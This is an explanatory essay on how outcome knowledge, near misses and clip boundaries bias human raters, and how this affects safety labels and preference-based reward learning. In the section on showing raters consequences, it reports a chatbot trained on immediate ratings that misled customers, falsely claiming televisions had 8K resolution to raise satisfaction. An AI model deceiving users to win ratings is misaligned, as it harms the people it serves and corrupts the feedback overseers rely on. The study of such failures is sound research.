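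Wittlin proposes a two-step test for whether the outcome should count when judging if somebody's estimate of a risk was reasonable. The outcome must make it more likely that the estimate was wrong, and a wrong estimate must be more likely than a correct one to be unreasonable. The crash on the bend passes the first step because it suggests that the risk was far above 0.059, but it fails the second if no driver could have detected the ice.

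Wittlin illustrates the value of outcomes as evidence with 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. A bad outcome follows 75% of the bad decisions and 25% of the good ones, so it raises the probability that a decision was bad from 50% to 75%. This result depends heavily on the illustrative proportions. If only one decision in ten is bad, the same outcome raises the probability from 10% to 25%, and the decision was still probably good. If half the decisions are bad but bad outcomes follow only 3% of them and 2% of the good ones, as might happen where serious accidents are rare, the probability rises from 50% to 60%. Wittlin accepts that jurors tend to give outcomes too much weight, and wants judges to balance that danger against the value of the evidence in each case.

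### Separating the risk from the reasons to expect it

Frank and Su each drive to work, alert and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2021) opens with this pair to introduce the philosophical problem of moral luck. People seem to blame Frank more than Su, but they also believe that a person is responsible only for what he or she can control, and neither driver controlled whether a child would jump in front of the car.

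Kneer and Skoczen think much of the extra blame comes from a mistake about probability. They tested this in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In the main scenario, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She usually pays for flood protection, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other a downpour that "nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

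Participants answered two questions about probability. One asked how likely a flood had been that year "from an objective point of view". The other asked whether Ms Russel had good reasons to believe that there would be no flood. Kneer and Skoczen use this second question to measure subjective probability, the risk as it looked from her position. In the icy bend example, the objective probability corresponds to the actual danger to the car, and the subjective probability to what the driver had reason to expect. Participants also rated whether Ms Russel had been aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved.

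In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. In the second, 84 others read both endings side by side, with a Ms Miller owning the other farm. The table shows how much harsher the ratings were after the flood, in standard deviations.

| What participants judged | Each person read one ending | Each person compared both |
|---|---|---|
| Objective probability of a flood | 0.66 | 0.03 (not significant) |
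| Subjective probability of a flood | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Recklessness | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

People who read only one ending could reasonably rate the objective probability higher when that ending was a flood, just as a crash is a reason to raise the estimate for the bend. The flood should have changed their view of Ms Russel's reasons only if it was evidence of what she knew, and in the story nobody had seen the downpour coming. Yet their ratings of the subjective probability rose at least as much as their ratings of the objective one.

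Kneer and Skoczen then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement. The ending affected blame through subjective probability and negligence. People who read about the flood thought Ms Russel had less reason to feel safe, so they considered her more negligent and blamed her more. Once the analysis accounted for these two judgements, the ending had no significant effect of its own on blame. The ending therefore seemed to increase blame by changing how much reason people thought she had to feel safe, which was the judgement they had least reason to change.

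By contrast, only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment passed through judgements of objective probability and negligence. The other two-thirds was direct. In a second scenario, in which a man speeds through an intersection and either hits another car or meets nobody, about three-quarters of the effect on punishment was direct.

A mediation analysis cannot show the order in which people form their judgements. Participants answered every question after reading the ending, so some may have blamed Ms Russel first and then decided that she had poor reasons. The same doubt applies to the drawbridge verdicts. Part of the ending's effect on blame may also not come from judgements of probability. When Kneer and Skoczen had an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5% in both versions, the two probability ratings no longer differed significantly between endings, but blame still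 differed by 0.38 standard deviations.

### Would people disown the effect?

Most of the gaps in the table shrink when people compare the two farms directly, and Kneer and Skoczen take this as a sign that the gaps reflect error. People who see both endings can tell that nothing else differs, so they would rate the two women differently if they thought a flood made a farmer more negligent. But more than 60% gave them identical ratings on each question except punishment, where 49% did. In the intersection scenario, 86% assigned the same blame whatever the outcome, and 48% the same punishment. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that most people consider outcomes relevant to punishment but not to probability or negligence, and probably not to blame. If so, the larger gaps among people who read only one ending would be mistakes by their own standards, and most of the puzzle about moral luck would disappear.

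That inference is weakest for blame. The effect of the flood on blame fell by less than a third, from 0.70 to 0.49, so a sizeable minority still blamed the unlucky farmer more when they saw both cases. Kneer and Skoczen call this result nonsignificant in their closing discussion, but it was significant in their analysis.

The side-by-side format also changes what people can infer from the ending. Someone who reads only about a flooded farm may reasonably suspect that the river was more dangerous than described, or that Ms Russel had seen warning signs. If they instead read two descriptions that match word for word, they will probably assume that the hidden facts match too, so the flood gives them no information about the risk and equal ratings are correct. A careful reasoner could therefore rate the cases differently when they are shown separately and equally when they are shown together,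 without making a mistake either time. People may also rate matching cases alike to look consistent.

A more direct test is to remove the hidden facts and ask people whether the outcome should count. Baron and Hershey asked this in their fourth experiment, with 29 students, and analysed ratings only from those who said that outcomes should not affect how they rated decisions. These students still rated decisions an average of 2.9 points higher after a good outcome, on a scale from −30 to 30, which is a small error by their own standard.

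Most of the online participants in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues endorsed letting the outcome count, so a company that collects safety labels can't assume that its raters would correct themselves if someone pointed out that the outcome had influenced them. Some would, but others would reply that they had answered the question as they understood it.

### Showing raters the consequences of AI advice

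Hindsight is more clearly helpful when people are judging how useful something was. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant's words influence that guess, so training can reward it for making customers too optimistic.

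Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. The difference lies in where the rater's picture of the world comes from. If U(s) is how well the user will fare when the true situation is s, then

immediate rating ≈ average of U(s) over the situations the user believes in after the chat

hindsight rating ≈ average of U(s) over situations drawn from a separate simulation

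The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing what the user believes, but it can't raise the hindsight rating that way, because what the products are like in the simulation doesn't depend on the chat. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing the products.

Liang and colleagues tried this with small open models that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see a table of three products and their features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, for a maximum of 1. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and supplied the ratings. Each task used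 10,000 comparisons for training.

During training on immediate ratings, a chatbot's simulated customers grew more satisfied, but their real scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real scores both rose, and the chatbot truthfully said that none of the products qualified.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, each trained on a different kind of rating. Participants rated the service out of 5 before and after those who bought something learned whether it met the requirement.

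| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the purchase | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, customers gave nearly the same ratings to a chatbot that misled them and one that helped them. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well customers had actually done. The experiment shows that people benefited from the finished chatbot, but since a language model supplied all the training feedback, it doesn't show whether human raters with hindsight would have trained it equally well.

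Hindsight ratings improved the chatbots because a customer's result is part of what "useful" means. But they can misjudge a single piece of advice. In some of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the product table did not specify a feature. Suppose a chatbot honestly tells two customers that a television's resolution is not specified, and both buy anyway. One television has 8K resolution and the other does not. Different ratings would correctly record that one customer fared better, but they would be wrong about the chatbot's decision about what to say, because it gave both customers the same advice.

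Training can average out some of this luck because it uses thousands of outcomes and rewards advice for how well it tends to work, whereas a reviewer who labels one decision sees only one outcome. But the luck averages out only if raters penalize failures in proportion to the loss. The supervisors of trainee doctors wrote more criticism after bad outcomes but no more praise after good ones. If raters of medical advice penalized failures too heavily, a model could learn not to recommend the bypass operation even to patients for whom it was the best choice.

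## Do raters judge what nearly happened, or what could have been prevented?

A label can also depend on outcomes that never happened. A rater who marks a near-crash as unsafe may mean that it could have become a crash, in which case the rater is imagining the same driving with worse luck, such as a slightly wetter road. Or the rater may mean that the driver could have avoided the near-crash by driving differently in the same circumstances.

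Raters who judge what nearly happened can reach a different answer from raters who judge what could have been prevented. If a truck swerves out of a side road and an alert driver stops half a metre short of it, the driver nearly crashed but could hardly have done better.

### When people say that something almost happened

Kahneman and Varey's *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (2012, a reprint of a 1990 essay) examines what people mean when they say that something almost happened. It distinguishes an outcome's disposition, which is its probability before the episode begins, from its propensity, which is how strongly events seem to be heading towards it as they unfold. A careful driver on a quiet road has a weak disposition to crash, but if the car starts sliding towards a barrier, the propensity is strong, and people will say afterwards that the driver almost crashed.

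Covey and Zhang (2014), in *The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility*, tested this with a coin game. They gave 82 students £2 each to bet that three coins would all match. The chance of winning started at 25%, then rose to 50% if the first two coins matched or fell to zero if they differed. In every losing combination, changing one coin would have produced a win.

Some students saw the coins stop one at a time. On a nine-point scale, they agreed more strongly that they "could have won" when they lost only on the third coin (6.43) than when they had already lost by the second (5.76). Students who saw all three coins stop at once rated the same combinations almost identically (5.92 and 5.90).

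Covey and Zhang consider the difference a bias, because the order of the coins does not change how many were wrong. But a student who took "could have won" to mean "was close to winning at some point" had reason to give the higher rating, since the chance of winning had reached 50%. Safety raters face the same ambiguity, because they can judge how risky a drive was as a whole or how bad it looked at its worst moment.

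How an event unfolds can also make it seem closer or more likely. In an earlier test described by Covey and Zhang, people read about a racehorse that stumbled just before the finish and narrowly lost. They thought it more likely that the horse could have won if it had been catching up than if it had followed steadily behind, although the losing margin was the same. Lench and Flores (2012), in *The fast and the dangerous*, found that people judge bad events more likely when they happen quickly. Two near-crashes with the same smallest gap between the cars may therefore get different labels if one gap closed faster.

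### Narrow margins and long drops

People often estimate a risk from how narrowly somebody escaped it. In *Flaks og uflaks*, Teigen (2011) describes a demonstration with two wheels of fortune. One has three large sectors, coloured red, blue and yellow. The other has 18 small ones, six of each colour. Red wins on both, so the chance of winning is one in three either way. Liv wins on the first wheel and Anne on the second. Of 89 students, 76 thought Anne would feel luckier and four chose Liv. Anne's wheel stopped on a narrow sector, so she was bound to be close to losing.

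Teigen argues that people judge how probable an outcome was by how close it came to happening. A car that stops at the edge of a cliff seems to have had a high chance of going over. In some experiments, people even rated death as more probable after a near-accident than after an actual accident.

The margin is often evidence of danger on the road, though it is irrelevant on the wheels, where anyone can work out the odds by counting the sectors. The automated controller in the braking example stopped 0.9 m short of the truck, and another 0.06 s of delay would have used up that distance. If the controller's delays vary by more than 0.06 s, the narrow margin is a good reason to expect a collision on another day.

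The severity of the imagined outcome matters too. Teigen showed 124 psychology students a photograph of a pickup truck that had broken through a guard rail in Utah and somersaulted over a drainage outlet. The driver had two broken ribs and an injured knee. The students rated how well five headlines suited the picture, from 1 to 10, then did the same for a photograph taken from further away, which showed a 200-foot drop beside the truck.

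Ratings for the headline "Incredible luck" rose from 5.71 to 8.48, while those for "An unlucky driver" fell from 2.61 to 1.31. The crash and the injuries were the same, but the students could now see what the driver had escaped. They all saw the close-up first and knew they could revise their ratings, which may have enlarged the change. The headlines were also about luck rather than safety.

A rater judging expected harm should consider the cliff, because a small mistake there can be fatal. But the cliff does not make the truck more likely to leave the road, and people may find it hard to separate likelihood from severity. Teigen and Kanten (2015) found in *A magnitude effect in judgments of subjective closeness* that people describe a severe event as closer than a mild one. Cropping a picture could therefore change both how bad the alternative outcome looks and how close it seems.

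People often feel lucky after a close escape. In *Hazards mean luck* (Teigen, 1998), students described dangerous situations and careless acts from their own lives, and they and their peers rated each episode. The more dangerous or careless the episode, the luckier it seemed. A driver who calls an evening lucky and a reviewer who calls it reckless may both be responding to how close the driver came to harm.

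### A near miss as a success or a warning

People who agree that a disaster was close can still draw opposite lessons from it. Researchers led by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley distinguish resilient near misses, which people attribute to good defences, from vulnerable ones, which they attribute to luck. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace-safety professionals, treats these mainly as two ways of seeing the same event. When the controller stops 0.9 m short of the truck, one rater may conclude that the brakes work and another that the system nearly failed.

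*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take more risks. People are more willing to take precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

People who have experienced a hazard can still read a near miss as reassuring. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies by the same three researchers on floods and hurricanes, in which both members of the public and professional risk experts took less protective action after a near miss. Teigen also cites an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley in which raters apparently treated a near miss as an ordinary success. They judged project managers who had succeeded through luck to be as competent as those who had succeeded without it, and far better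 than unlucky ones.

In the earlier example of the icy bend, such raters would miss useful evidence. If they know only that a car got through safely, they should lower their estimate of the risk. But if they also see the car slide and recover, and cars slide only on ice, they should raise the estimate from 0.059 to 0.5, the chance of a crash on an icy bend, even though the car didn't crash.

Individual raters may consistently favour one reading. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures how readily someone sees a near miss as a sign of vulnerability. The scores helped predict how people responded to a fictional near-disaster. After watching several hundred near-crashes, some raters may come to see them as normal driving.

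### Stopping the clip just before the crash

Raters can feel that they know the outcome even when it is hidden from them. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) found that people who had not seen a crash could be more certain of it than people who had.

University of Illinois News Bureau's *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say* describes a study of 117 undergraduates, based on two highway crashes that had gone to court. Some students watched animations that showed the road from above, while others read descriptions with diagrams. In a 19-second animation, a car tried to overtake a truck and hit another truck coming the other way. In an 11-second one, a truck steered around a slow vehicle turning into its path and hit an oncoming bus.

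Some students saw or read about the crash, while others got an account that stopped before it. All estimated the probabilities of a serious accident, a minor accident and no accident. The researchers asked those who knew the ending to answer as if they did not. Knowing about the crash raised the estimates, as in the text experiments described earlier, but the effect was more than twice as large with animation.

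The opposite happened when the animation stopped just before the impact. According to Jarrett (2006), in *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court*, those viewers thought a crash more likely than any other group did, including the people who had seen the crash. Roese and colleagues call this reversal the propensity effect. It did not occur with text and diagrams, or when the animation stopped well before the crash.

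*The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010) suggests that people mistake the ease of following a moving object for knowledge of where it will end up, as when a baseball fan "just knows" that a ball is leaving the park. The effect disappeared when participants viewed the same traffic scenes as still pictures, at their own speed, instead of in motion. A rater who steps through a video frame by frame may therefore judge it differently from one who plays it.

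Part of the result may have a less psychological explanation. Jarrett writes that the people who saw the crash estimated its likelihood from the moment of the driver's error. If the shortened animation ran past that moment, its viewers were judging a more dangerous situation. But a later stopping point would presumably also have raised the estimates of people who read the text, and their estimates showed no reversal. The evidence comes from students judging two crashes, so the size of the effect in other footage is uncertain.

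Where a clip ends can change the correct label even when raters have no bias. In the braking example, ending the clip one second earlier leaves a gap of 35 m instead of 20 m. If the human driver's one-second delay starts there, the car stops 3.9 m short of the truck, so the scene is safe with an ordinary driver. If the clip instead ends 0.3 s after the original snapshot, with the car still at full speed, the gap is 15.5 m and no braking can prevent a collision.

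The propensity effect could add to this real change. A company might end each clip at the moment of hardest braking to keep raters from learning the outcome, but that is also when a crash seems most certain. Another company could label the same drives, end each clip two seconds earlier, and report far fewer unsafe scenes.

The rater's viewpoint also affects the judgment. Roese and colleagues point out that an animated reconstruction gives its audience much more information than the drivers had at the time. A rater watching from above can see an oncoming bus that the truck driver could not.

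### Choosing when to press stop

In *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents* (Calvillo and Gomes, 2010), one group watched eight animations, knowing that some contained accidents, and stopped each one when they felt certain that an accident would occur. The other group knew that every animation contained an accident and watched each one to the end. On a second viewing, they stopped it when they thought a first-time viewer would be certain.

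The people who had seen the endings stopped the animations closer to the accident. Calvillo and Gomes interpret this as hindsight bias, because knowing when the accident happened pulled the answers towards that moment. But if both groups mostly stopped before the impact, the informed viewers expected others to become certain later. Someone who thought the crash had been obvious all along should have stopped the animation sooner. The result therefore also fits the propensity effect, in which people who do not know the ending become certain too readily. The groups' instructions also differed, because only one group knew that there would always be an accident.

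A robot's supervisor presses a stop button live, and a reviewer may later mark the point on the recording where the supervisor should have pressed it. If reviewers behave like Calvillo and Gomes's informed viewers, they will mark a later point and may count a reasonable early press as a false alarm.

### Naming a cause

A rater who thinks about what could have prevented an event has to name something somebody could have done differently, which can make the event seem more foreseeable. Roese and Vohs discuss this in their 2012 review *Hindsight Bias*, which has the same title as the Brazilian replication described earlier.

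Thinking only that a lost match could have been won tends to reduce hindsight bias, because it reminds people that the result was open. But thinking "if she had trained harder, she would have won" can increase it, because the missing training explains the defeat and makes it seem predictable. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who first writes down what a driver should have done may overestimate how easily the driver could have foreseen the crash.

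Roese and Vohs also describe a malpractice case in which a physician missed a tumour on an X-ray. A second physician, who has a later X-ray showing an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have seen it on the earlier image, though that image looks fine to the unaided eye. The second physician is comparing the first with an imagined better doctor who knows where to look. Whether a reviewer finds that somebody could have prevented a harm depends on how much skill and information the reviewer imagines that person having.

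### What reviewers meant by a preventable death

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 US hospital patients a year. It drew these figures from studies in which physicians read patients' records and judged whether better care would have prevented the harm. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the evidence, those studies did not define a preventable event or formally test the reliability of the physicians' judgements.

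In a 2001 study, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer asked reviewers to be more specific. Hayward explains in Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) that they wanted to know "what physician reviewers truly meant when they said a death was preventable". According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals.

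The reviewers made the usual judgment about whether optimal care could have prevented the death. They also estimated the patient's chances with optimal care, including the chance of living another three months in good health.

| What the reviewers judged | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable by optimal care | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
| Patient would have lived three more months in good health | 0.5% |

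The first figure is about 45 times the last, but the numbers can shrink this much without any reviewer changing their mind. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 records and thinks that 20 of the patients had a 15% chance of leaving hospital alive with the best care, while the other 80 had no chance. The reviewer can honestly call 20 deaths "possibly preventable", but the expected number of patients saved is 20 × 0.15 = 3. If only one in five of the patients saved would have been alive and well three months later, that number falls to 0.6.

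"Possibly preventable" includes every patient who had even a small chance of being saved. An estimate of lives saved weights each patient by the size of that chance, and the three-month condition adds a judgment about prognosis that the word "preventable" doesn't include. Hayward says that the errors mostly involved difficult decisions about very sick patients, and that many were differences of opinion rather than blunders. Better care may improve such patients' odds only slightly.

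Newspapers converted the results into a new national total of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths. Leape (2001), who had worked on both the Institute of Medicine report and one of its main sources, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, objected strongly in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* He thought it ethically indefensible to suggest that an error matters less because the patient was going to die soon anyway. Investigators study errors to protect future patients, who may have decades to live.

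That objection concerns what the label is for. A hospital needs patients' prognoses to know how many people would be alive with better care, but not to know whether its staff gave proper care. When judging the care itself, a serious lapse should count even if it shortened the patient's life by only a day. Hayward agreed that hospitals had extensive quality problems and said that nobody should take the low figure to mean that errors are unimportant.

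Leape also argued that the 0.5% estimate rested on about seven patients (6% of the 111 cases), too few to support a claim about hospital deaths in general. He added that the patients were elderly veterans and that only 62 of the cases had more than one review.

Two statisticians whom Leape consulted questioned how Hayward and Hofer had combined the reviewers' estimates. They objected, among other things, to the use of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. When reviewers disagree about a patient who probably had little chance of survival, averaging the log-odds and converting back gives a lower answer than averaging the probabilities. If one reviewer puts the chance of survival at 50% and another at 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the log-odds method gives about 9%. Part of the fall from 6% to 0.5% may therefore come from the statistics rather than from the more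 specific question. This objection doesn't affect the fall from 22.7% to 6%, which comes from requiring "probably" instead of "possibly".

The two sides largely agreed on the broader label. Leape noted that the 6% figure was close to the Harvard study's 8%, and he thought it should have made the headlines as confirmation of the earlier estimates.

Hayward's work influenced later reviews of hospital deaths, including the review of English hospitals set out in NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021). Some reviews now state the threshold in the result. In one large review, trained reviewers judged that 3.6% of deaths had at least a 50% chance of being avoidable. This figure counts a death with a 50% chance the same as one that was almost certainly avoidable, and it excludes deaths with a lower chance, so it does not measure how many lives better care would have saved.

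## What does a preference between two clips say about what comes before and after them?

Many AI developers show raters two clips and ask which is better, rather than asking whether a single clip is good or bad. This is called preference labelling. A reward function is a rule that gives points to each move, and a learning algorithm searches for the one that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train an agent to collect as many points as it can. The shopping chatbots described earlier learned from comparisons like these.

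Where each clip starts and stops is still a problem when raters compare clips. A rater who prefers one clip may like what happened in it, expect what follows it to be better, or think that its driver responded better to a bad starting position. The algorithm receives only the choice, so its designers have to assume what the rater was comparing.

### Counting only what happens in the clip

Most designers have assumed that raters compare partial returns. A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it, ignoring what comes before and after. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

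P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of two points gives the higher-scoring clip an 88% chance, and a lead of four gives it 98%, so the formula allows for raters who sometimes choose the lower-scoring clip. In the partial-return model, the score is the partial return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the weakness of the partial-return model with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first clip stops just before the car hits the wall. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape loses points within its clip, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the first clip. The score leaves out the crash because it happens after the clip ends,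 just as a present-harm label counts a frame from just before an impact as safe.

### Comparing the clip with the best possible behaviour

Knox and colleagues propose that raters compare regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from its starting state. If every move has a certain result,

regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

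V*(s) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from state s onward. The safety value V(s) defined earlier takes the lowest margin instead of a total. Regret is zero if every move in the clip was the best available and positive otherwise. The regret model uses the same logistic formula, with negative regret as the score.

For example, a delivery robot stands at a junction six moves from a depot. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for arriving, so V* at the junction is 10 − 6 = 4. If it drives off a cliff, it loses 10 points in all and the trip ends. Three clips each show two moves from the junction. In the direct clip, the robot follows an inland road towards the depot. In the detour clip, it turns onto a side track and comes back. In the cliff clip, it takes a path as short as the inland road but along a cliff, and the clip ends with the robot at the edge.

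| Clip | Rewards in the clip | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2 | 6 | 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 |
| Detour | −2 | 4 | 4 − (−2 + 4) = 2 |
| Cliff | −2 | 6 | 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split for every pair, because all three clips have the same rewards. The regret model predicts that 88% of choices will favour the direct clip over the detour. But it predicts an even split between the direct clip and the cliff clip, because V* measures the return the robot would get by driving perfectly from the edge onward. If the edge were crumbling and no move could save the robot, V*(end) would be −10 and the regret would be 16. The regret model therefore penalizes a clip heavily for entering a doomed state, but not for entering a state that is dangerous only because this robot drives badly.

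When luck affects the results, Knox and colleagues compare each action with the best one before the result is known:

regret = sum over the moves of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves perfectly. Under this formula, bad luck adds no regret. If the bypass operation was the best choice given its 8% death rate, the physician's regret is zero even if the patient dies. The simpler formula would count the death against the physician, much as a rater with outcome bias does. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training and the design of the labelling screen can influence which way they judge.

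If raters look only at rewards, an algorithm may also be unable to learn which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning w points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether w is 9 or 11, so the algorithm can't learn from any number of these choices whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret prefers the gamble if w is 11 and the safe option if w is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

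Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, choices based on regret always contain enough information to work out the best behaviour. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when the agent knows more than they do.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned the rules by driving the van, finishing with two trips on the map used in the experiment. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them showing three moves.

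Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 for preferring hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons, so the results come from attentive raters who knew the rules.

Where the van started and ended affected people's choices, even after accounting for the rewards in the clips. Knox and colleagues grouped pairs of clips by whether their partial returns differed by $1 or $2. Within each group, people tended to favour the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with correlations of at least 0.3.

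The regret model also predicted choices better than the partial-return model, though neither did very well. On choices held back from the fitting, the regret model typically gave the option people chose a probability of about 56%, compared with about 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing.

A more flexible model, with separate weights for the start, the rewards and the end, reached about 58%. It weighted the value of the end state almost as much as the rewards (0.94 to 1), but the value of the start only about half as much (0.53). People seem to have made some allowance for a van that started in a bad position, but less than the regret formula does. If reviewers of real drives do the same, they will partly blame drivers for trouble that began before the clip.

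The choice of model mattered more when Knox and colleagues used the 1,437 comparisons they had collected to train a van. An algorithm that assumed regret learned to drive almost perfectly, while one that assumed partial return did far worse than a van moving at random.

The van failed because the two clips in each of these pairs contained the same number of moves before the trip ended. Adding $2 to the reward for every move would raise both partial returns equally, so the predicted choices would stay the same. The algorithm therefore couldn't determine whether driving cost money or earned it, and if driving earned money, the van could collect more by continuing to drive than by arriving. Knox and colleagues then added comparisons between trips that ended at different times. With the full set, both models led to nearly perfect driving, but the regret model did so more often when the algorithm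 had only about 90 comparisons or fewer.

### When an algorithm mistakes regret for reward

If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns approximate advantages instead of rewards, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The advantage of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the negative of its regret. In the robot example, turning onto the side track and driving towards the depot each have a reward of −1. Driving towards the depot has an advantage of 0, but turning onto the side track has an advantage of −2 because the robot also has to use a move to come back.

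Mistaking advantages for rewards does no harm if the algorithm learns the advantages exactly. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so the agent still behaves perfectly. It may even learn faster, because each advantage already includes the long-term consequences of the action.

But an algorithm learns only estimates of the advantages, and comparisons between clips of equal length again can't rule out a constant added to every estimate. In the robot example, the advantages of driving onto the side track and back add up to −2. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, this two-move loop scores −2 + 3 = 1, so the robot can collect points forever by repeating it. If every estimate is too low, even the best moves lose points, so the agent can score higher by quitting a job that should continue indefinitely.

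In the follow-up, Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations on small grids to compare an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether a loop gained or lost points and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task. Adding clips that continued after the end of a trip, with every later step worth zero, reduced the problem but did not remove it. A program that followed the regret model made all the choices, so the simulations do not show how often human raters would cause this failure.

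Advantages can also go out of date. If the inland road and the cliff path both close, the side track may become the robot's best way forward, but the robot will still have learned to avoid it. The actual penalty for a move will still be 1 point.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Raters usually compare single answers, and developers train the chatbot as if nothing after each answer mattered. This would be hard to justify for a long conversation if raters compared partial returns, but it makes sense if they compare regret, because their choices then already reflect how well each answer sets up what follows. This may help explain why developers have trained capable chatbots using a partial-return model that describes raters poorly.

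### Allowing the rater to be wrong about the future

The regret model assumes that raters know what the best behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace that knowledge with the rater's own expectation:

bootstrapped return = rewards in the clip + V(end)

Here V(end) is the reward the rater expects after the clip, whether or not the rater is right. It depends on the assumed policy and on how the rater thinks the world works.

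This model can explain why someone would avoid the cliff clip. Suppose a rater thinks the robot has a one in ten chance of falling from the edge and will otherwise drive perfectly. Then V(end) is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4, and the cliff clip's bootstrapped return is 2.4, compared with 4 for the direct clip. The model therefore predicts the rater will choose the direct clip 83% of the time. A rater who trusts the robot completely would have no preference.

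Marklund and Van Roy aim to separate what raters want from what they believe. In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot ends at the left edge.

An algorithm that assumes preferences reflect regret, and is given a grid that doesn't wrap around, will infer that the rater values moving left for its own sake. An algorithm that assumes preferences reflect the bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to V, the rater's expectation, and still learn that the goal is the treasure. Clips that end in the same place help separate rewards from expectations, because V(end) is then the same for both clips and the choice depends only on the rewards.

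Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two assumptions:

- A reward function can express the rater's goals.
- The rater compares clips by imagining how each would continue, with one fixed idea of how the agent behaves and how the world works. In that imagined world, a clip has only passing effects, so where it ends makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run.

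Under these assumptions, some combination of a reward function and a value function accounts for all the rater's choices between clips. The reward function in any such combination also ranks possible futures as the rater would, even if the rater is wrong about the world.

The assumption that effects are temporary fits many safety labels poorly, since a fatal crash or a permanently deleted archive changes everything that follows. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary states to the model can account for some choices that violate this assumption. This may help if raters treat a crash as a large but limited loss, but not if they think no amount of good driving could make up for one.

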